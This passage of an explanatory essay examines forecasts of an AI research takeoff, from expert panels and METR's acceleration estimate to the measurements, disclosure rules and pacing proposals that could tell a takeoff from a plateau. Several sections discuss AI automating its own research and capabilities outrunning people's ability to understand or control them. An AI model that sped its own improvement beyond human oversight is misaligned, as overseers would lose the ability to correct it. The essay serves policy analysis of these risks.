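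The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, panelists estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. In April, Kokotajlo had expected a comparable milestone around 2029 and Lifland around 2033.

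The superforecasters gave the earlier date this time, so they are not always the more sceptical group. The expert groups also differ, since METR's eight experts already worked on AI or forecast its progress, whereas this panel's experts include many from economics and policy.

The panel answered in April and May, before AI solved the Millennium Prize problem and before METR's report on Anthropic, so the dates it gave can't show whether those events changed anyone's mind. Later rounds could, because the panel has begun to repeat its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round about AI speeding up AI research. Asking the same people those questions again would be an inexpensive way to find out whether the evidence of 2026 changed their minds.

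### Forecasters surprised by the doubling

METR's estimate for Anthropic surprised many people who already took the possibility of a takeoff seriously. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

Greenblatt's forecast was far from METR's central estimate of about 1.7, but it may not have been as wrong as that suggests. METR would not have been surprised if overall progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its effect was a factor of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

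Lifland and colleagues found the estimate "very unexpected". It put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario in February, they marked the same quantity as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Part of the change could be real acceleration, but nobody is measuring the quantity well if it can go from behind schedule to well ahead in nine months.

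In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their preferred basis for forecasting automated coding was now how much AI speeds up programmers.

They do record their reasons, which lets outsiders check how they change their minds. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project explains that one reason was Claude Opus 4.6. After seeing it, he cut the time horizon he thought AI would need, at 80% success, from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. So roughly a third of the shift came from a judgement about how impressive one model was, which may be sound but which sceptics can now dispute.

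People reacted very differently to the same report. Cotra called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly, since he had already made the major changes. He was surprised that others were surprised, because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. Both reactions can be right, because how much a result should change someone's mind depends on what they expected before it.

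### Whether losing should have changed minds

None of these recorded changes was a switch between expecting a takeoff and expecting a plateau. Christiano lost a bet about how sudden a takeoff would be, *AI 2027* changed its dates, and Todd adopted the faster trend. Christiano had foreseen something like this when he was arranging the bet, writing, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined."

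His own figures show why that can be reasonable. He gave the gold medal an 8% chance, so it was a big surprise, but it was only 2.3 times as likely with a hard takeoff as without one.

Small losses add up, though. Someone who gives the takeoff view 10% and loses three independent bets, each with a ratio of 2.3, should end up at about 59%. If they are still at 10%, either they never believed the ratios or they haven't updated on the losses. Christiano wanted a bigger portfolio of bets for this reason. The scores in Todd's review don't yet make up such a portfolio, because most of them depend on the same trend and few of the forecasters had said what a wrong forecast would imply about takeoff.

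How much people should change their minds therefore depends on what they predicted. A plateau supporter who thought AI wouldn't solve a great mathematical problem until the 2050s should change their mind substantially, especially if they thought so because they believed AI can't have original ideas. Benchmark results give Narayanan and Kapoor little reason to change theirs, since they had already written that AI might soon saturate benchmarks and that this would not make the underlying jobs easy to automate. A doubling in the pace of AI research gives them more reason, because it casts doubt on a prediction they signed.

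When FutureSearch charted how forecasters' dates had moved, it found that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do rarely update them. People who make no specific predictions are left out of reviews like Todd's, where the people who look worst are the ones who gave numbers. A reader can fairly give less weight to an expert who has never named a result that would count against their view, however well they explain results afterwards.

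## Choosing measurements that separate the views early enough

Experts can name a result that would count against their view only if someone is measuring something that could produce it. A useful measurement must give different results depending on which view is right, while there is still time to act. Most candidate measurements meet only one of these conditions.

### The ladder from engineering to strategy

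Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research roughly by how hard they look to automate. They put software and hardware engineering at the easy end, followed by running experiments, having ideas, and finally strategy and leadership, such as setting a team's direction and prioritizing projects. In January 2026 they knew of several benchmarks for engineering and a few for experiments, but none for having ideas or for strategy and leadership.

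Results from the bottom of the ladder come early but barely separate the views, because AI should do well there under either one. Success at the top would separate them sharply, but AI may not achieve it until shortly before it can run all of the research. Toner and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to time how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. Suppose it takes three years to get from engineering to experiments and eighteen months from experiments to ideas. If the next step again takes half as long, AI reaches strategy nine months later. If the step to ideas had taken five years instead, a plateau would look more likely. But two intervals are very little to extrapolate from, and their length depends on which score counts as reaching a rung.

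Researchers have since begun to test the upper rungs, for example with the unpublished questions that Kirgis and colleagues set. Progress is slow because a realistic test needs training code, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep these materials private, and any that are public may already be in a model's training data.

Toner and colleagues also want better measures of how well AI handles messy tasks and learns new skills on the job, two general weaknesses. AI would probably have to overcome both before it could run research, so progress on them should be visible earlier than progress in research itself. Learning on the job already looks less like a lasting barrier, since the best models now improve when they replay a board game. Messy tasks are the better test, provided that people who expect a plateau say beforehand which ones AI will still fail.

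### Signs inside companies

Company records show what people let AI do, which benchmarks of its abilities don't measure. For example, they can show how a company divides its compute between experiments designed by people and those designed by AI. If managers give AI's experiments a growing share, they have come to trust its judgement, an ability that many plateau supporters expect to remain human. Toner and colleagues would also measure how often people review or correct the AI's work, and what fraction of improvements would merit naming an AI as first author.

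Hiring is another sign. A company that lays off junior engineers while recruiting scientists probably expects AI to take over engineering soon and science later. But in a fast takeoff, people could lose their role in the research before the company changes whom it hires.

The gap between a company's internal models and the ones it sells is easier to measure. A company that depends on AI for its own research may wait longer before selling its best model. But the gap can grow for unrelated reasons. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks.

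Toner and colleagues mark three measures as both especially valuable and easy to collect: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the pace of progress in AI research, and researchers' own impressions. None of them separates the two views well. Task length can't reveal a distant ceiling, a doubled pace of progress is consistent with either view, and people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. The division of compute between human and AI ideas would be more informative than any of the three, but Toner and colleagues don't give it either label.

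People outside the companies may not notice an acceleration in the products they use. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares them to a bystander who watches one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300, and finds it hard to see a difference that is enormous to anyone inside the cars.

### A number that companies could publish now

Cunningham and colleagues list the data needed to tell whether the feedback loop sustains itself. The biggest gaps are in data on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how companies divide their research budgets, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. To estimate efficiency, they mainly need to know how much compute went into training each model since 2024. They would also like staff numbers by role and seniority, and a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to productivity.

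One item on the list deserves particular attention, the amount that companies spend on running AI for their own research. It provides an estimate of the hardest term in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. If a company spends its research money efficiently, then

gain in research effort per index point = γ × S

S is the share of the research budget that pays for running AI, and γ measures how much a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to effective AI labour. Existing estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so switching to a model that scores one point higher is equivalent to running 15–30% more copies of the old one.

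| Share of research budget spent on running AI | Gain in research effort per index point |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5–3% |
| 30% | 4.5–9% |
| 50% | 7.5–15% |
| 80% | 12–24% |

The loop needs a gain of about 15% a point to sustain itself, so by this estimate a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. The first row matches the small gain that Naam's argument implies. Anthropic's staff reports imply a gain of 9%, which would require a share of 30–60%. If a company published its share, that figure would help to decide between Naam's argument and the staff reports.

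Nobody outside the companies knows that figure. OpenAI reported that the share of research compute going to its coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The share can't have been more than 1% at the start, but it could have ended at 2% or 80%. The estimates of γ are also shaky, because they combine two older studies that used different tasks and models. And a budget reflects what managers believe AI is worth, and they may be wrong.

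### Experiments that could start today

Many company records become informative only once AI is taking over the research, but the experiments Ho and Whitfill propose, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, could begin earlier. If researchers with small budgets discover nearly as much as those with large ones, a shortage of compute is unlikely to stop a takeoff. The budgets would have to differ by a factor of ten or more to reveal such a limit.

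Ho and Whitfill also suggest a cheaper check of existing records, to see whether progress comes mostly from companies with a lot of compute or from the same set of researchers. None of this tests whether AI can do research without people. A favourable result would remove one obstacle to a takeoff but would not refute the plateau view's main claim.

*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* grades possible findings by how far they would move one forecaster.

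| Finding | Strength |
|---|---|
| Progress keeps accelerating after chip supplies near their limit | Strong |
| A good randomised trial shows that research labour brings compounding gains | Strong |
| Universities and others with few chips keep making large contributions | Strong |
| Methods from small experiments carry over to large models | Strong |
| Companies with less compute keep up through talent | Medium |
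| AI makes programmers much faster | Weak |
| Mathematical theory proves useful for improving AI | Weak |

Publishing such grades makes it harder to reinterpret a result afterwards. Muon already provides some evidence of this kind, because it did well in the NanoGPT contest and later helped to train much larger models, but one success can't show how often small-scale methods carry over. However, the list includes grades only for findings that favour a takeoff. If those findings would raise the forecaster's probability of a takeoff, their absence has to lower it, but the list doesn't include the size of that reduction.

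The forecaster expects "reasonably decisive evidence by 2030". That may be too late, since Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

One reader objected that a takeoff might depend on an ability that people can't scale up, such as working out centuries of theory without experiments. Evidence about human researchers, or about early AI that resembles them, would then be uninformative. If a new model didn't start a takeoff, this would show only that its abilities weren't enough, and the next model's might be. The forecaster replied that early in a takeoff AI will probably still work much like a large human workforce, so poor returns at that stage should count against a takeoff. The objection is coherent, but it could be used to explain away almost any failure of the takeoff view, so someone who relies on it should have given it a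 definite probability beforehand.

The table below compares the main candidates. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Measurement | How well it separates the views | When it becomes informative |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering benchmarks | Poorly | Early |
| Messy tasks | Fairly well, if failures persist | Probably well before full automation |
| Share of budget spent on running AI | Fairly well | As soon as companies publish it |
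| Randomised compute budgets | Well for a compute ceiling, not for a human one | When the experiment ends |
| Compute given to AI's own ideas | Well | While AI is taking over the research |
| Hiring and layoffs | Fairly well | Possibly too late |
| Benchmarks for strategy and leadership | Very well | Shortly before full automation |

### How much warning a feedback loop gives

Even with the best measurements, a faster explosion leaves less warning. In the growth equation used earlier, efficiency A improves at a rate of Aᵉ and explodes if the total elasticity e is above 1. Suppose an observer can recognise an explosive path once its efficiency is 50% higher than on a path whose elasticity is equally far below 1. With elasticities of 1.1 and 0.9, this takes 2 units of time and the explosion comes at 10, which leaves 8 units of warning. With 1.5 and 0.5, it takes only 0.86 units, but the explosion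 comes at 2, which leaves about 1.1.

If efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, one unit is about 11 months:

| Elasticities compared | Months until the explosion | Months until the gap reaches 50% | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 0.9 | 110 | 22 | 88 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 22 | 9 | 13 |
| 2 and 0 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Waiting for proof works worst for the most dangerous kind of takeoff, because stronger feedback is visible sooner but leaves less time to prepare. A government that needs eighteen months would have plenty of time in the first case and too little in the others.

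More precise measurements would help somewhat. An observer who could recognise a 10% gap would have about 17 months left in the middle case instead of 13, but a three-month delay in publishing a company's data would cancel most of that gain. The calculation also assumes that the observer knows the initial growth rate, and current estimates differ widely. Real warnings would probably come later than the table implies.

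None of these comparisons can detect a ceiling that has not yet begun to slow research. Suppose the elasticity is 1.5 until efficiency has risen 100-fold, then drops to 0.5. For almost 20 of the 22 months, efficiency follows the same path as in an explosion. A government that waited to see whether a ceiling would appear would not find out until efficiency had already risen 100-fold.

### When preparing is worth the cost

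A government doesn't need to know which view is right before it acts. Suppose a preparation costs C and would avert a loss L if a takeoff happens. It is worth paying for on average when

probability of takeoff > C ÷ L

If a measure costs $10 billion and would avert a $1 trillion loss in a takeoff, it is worth paying for at any probability of takeoff above 1%. Someone who puts that probability at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% should both support it. They should disagree only about measures that cost between 2% and 60% of the loss they would avert. If the $10 billion measure would avert only a tenth of the $1 trillion loss, the threshold rises to 10%, and the first person should oppose it.

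The rule also helps to decide when better evidence is worth waiting for. Suppose a reader gives a takeoff a 20% chance and is considering a preparation with a threshold of 5%. Even evidence four times as likely under the plateau view would lower the chance only to 6%, still above the threshold, so there's no point in waiting for it. If the threshold is 30%, evidence three times as likely under the takeoff view would raise the chance to 43% and reverse the decision. Measurements are therefore most valuable for decisions that involve large sacrifices, such as whether to slow research down. But waiting can also raise the threshold, which doubles if a late start halves the loss that the preparation averts.

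L may be the hardest quantity to estimate. Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed widely about the consequences of faster AI progress even when they assumed the same acceleration. The rule also counts losses in proportion to their size, although many people would give extra weight to avoiding an irreversible catastrophe.

### Measures that are useful under either view

Some preparations also bring a benefit B if no takeoff happens. The threshold then falls to about (C − B) ÷ L, and if B is at least as large as C, the preparation is worth making whatever the probability of a takeoff. This applies to general resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from disruptions that AI causes. Toner and colleagues call such preparations "low-regret" and include those for upheaval in the labour market.

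The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes more specific proposals. It proposes using AI to find and patch flaws in widely used open-source software, and spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system for pathogens. It estimates that Chinese and open-weight models follow the best American ones by about eight months, so a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos would be widely available to Chinese organisations by the end of 2026. Better cyber defences would help against that threat even if AI research stopped speeding up tomorrow.

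Resilience can't replace other preparations entirely. Defences against biological attacks depend on factories and physical infrastructure, which take longer to build than an attack takes to carry out. A rapid takeoff could also produce threats that nobody had planned for. IFP claims only that a more resilient society could tolerate more capable AI before anyone had to slow the research down.

### Who should see the data

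Better information is also fairly cheap to collect, but almost all of it comes from what companies choose to release. Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which companies give the government detailed data and the public a summary. The US government could ask for the data or, if necessary, demand them under existing powers such as the Defense Production Act. Toner and colleagues also want stronger protection for whistleblowers, because most existing laws cover people who report illegal acts, and secretly accelerating AI research might not be illegal.

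Requiring companies by law to disclose data could backfire. Workshop participants with government experience said that companies were willing to share information informally. A legal requirement might lead company lawyers to restrict what employees could say, and the list of required data could soon be out of date.

IFP wants companies to publish nearly all the kinds of data that Toner and colleagues list, but it opposes a legal mandate for most of them. It would limit mandates to risk management, serious incidents, whistleblower protection and documents describing how a company wants its models to behave. This position is hard to understand, because IFP also argues that the public interest in companies' automation of research outweighs their commercial concerns, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The forecaster who published the graded list wants legislation.

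The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that IFP describes, comes closer to addressing the disputed ability. It would require reports on internal models that have shown, without being prompted, that they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Companies could still argue about what counts as "materially".

Another option is to let outsiders work inside the companies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators "with employee-like access" among the principles that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes for legislation. This could make assessments like METR's routine. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic already strongly influenced some forecasters. Before then, Kokotajlo had given only an even chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029.

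### The option to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that their companies could be close to automating AI research, that nobody can predict exactly how much this will speed up progress, and that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it does not ask for an immediate slowdown. Developing the tools would require giving up far less than a slowdown would, so a much lower probability of takeoff is enough to justify it.

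The letter says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. All the companies would have more time for safety work if they slowed down together, but a company that slows down alone falls behind the others.

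IFP divides the letter's argument into three claims. It finds real but uncertain evidence for the first, that companies are approaching full automation of AI research. The second, that this would be dangerous, depends more on qualitative arguments. The third is that pacing is a good response, which depends on how governments and companies do it. IFP also notes that in August, Anthropic's own benchmarks showed faster progress since Mythos, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks did not.

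IFP proposes an if-then rule under which governments and companies would agree beforehand on which automated research is too risky. A company that crossed that threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute to safety work, resilience or useful products. The rule could appeal to both camps. Someone who expects a plateau and gives the threshold a 5% chance of being reached would expect only 5% of the losses from a slowdown, while someone who expects a takeoff would get a commitment before it is needed.

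The rule would work only if the threshold came well before the danger and everyone could tell when a company had crossed it. Anthropic's twofold threshold shows how easily a single cut-off leads to disputes. Countries would also have to check that others were keeping the agreement. Researchers are working on devices that could infer what kind of work a data centre's chips are doing from its power use, without revealing any secrets. But IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on such verification. Someone would have to pay to develop it long before anyone knew whether a takeoff was coming.

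### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic has already slowed down slightly on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the decision, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

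In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the six-week delay may postpone a takeoff by less than that, since research can continue with existing models and competitors don't have to wait.

The waiting period could have a larger effect, since it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model with different waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Sixty days is the low end of what Amodei proposes for AI companies in general, and the resulting delay is less than a quarter of the eighteen months that the government in the earlier example needs. These figures depend on the assumption that a takeoff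 is coming, and METR's estimate for Anthropic has already given the AI Futures Project reason to doubt its modelling. If the plateau view is right, the delays have some commercial cost and little safety benefit, because the danger was not imminent.

Reactions to the announcement differed. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the direction but wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. IFP warns that slowing AI could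 also delay economic growth and new cures.

Better evidence about takeoff would settle only part of this disagreement. Lifland and Amodei both take the danger of rapid self-improvement seriously, but they disagree about how long safety work will take and whether China would agree to slow down.
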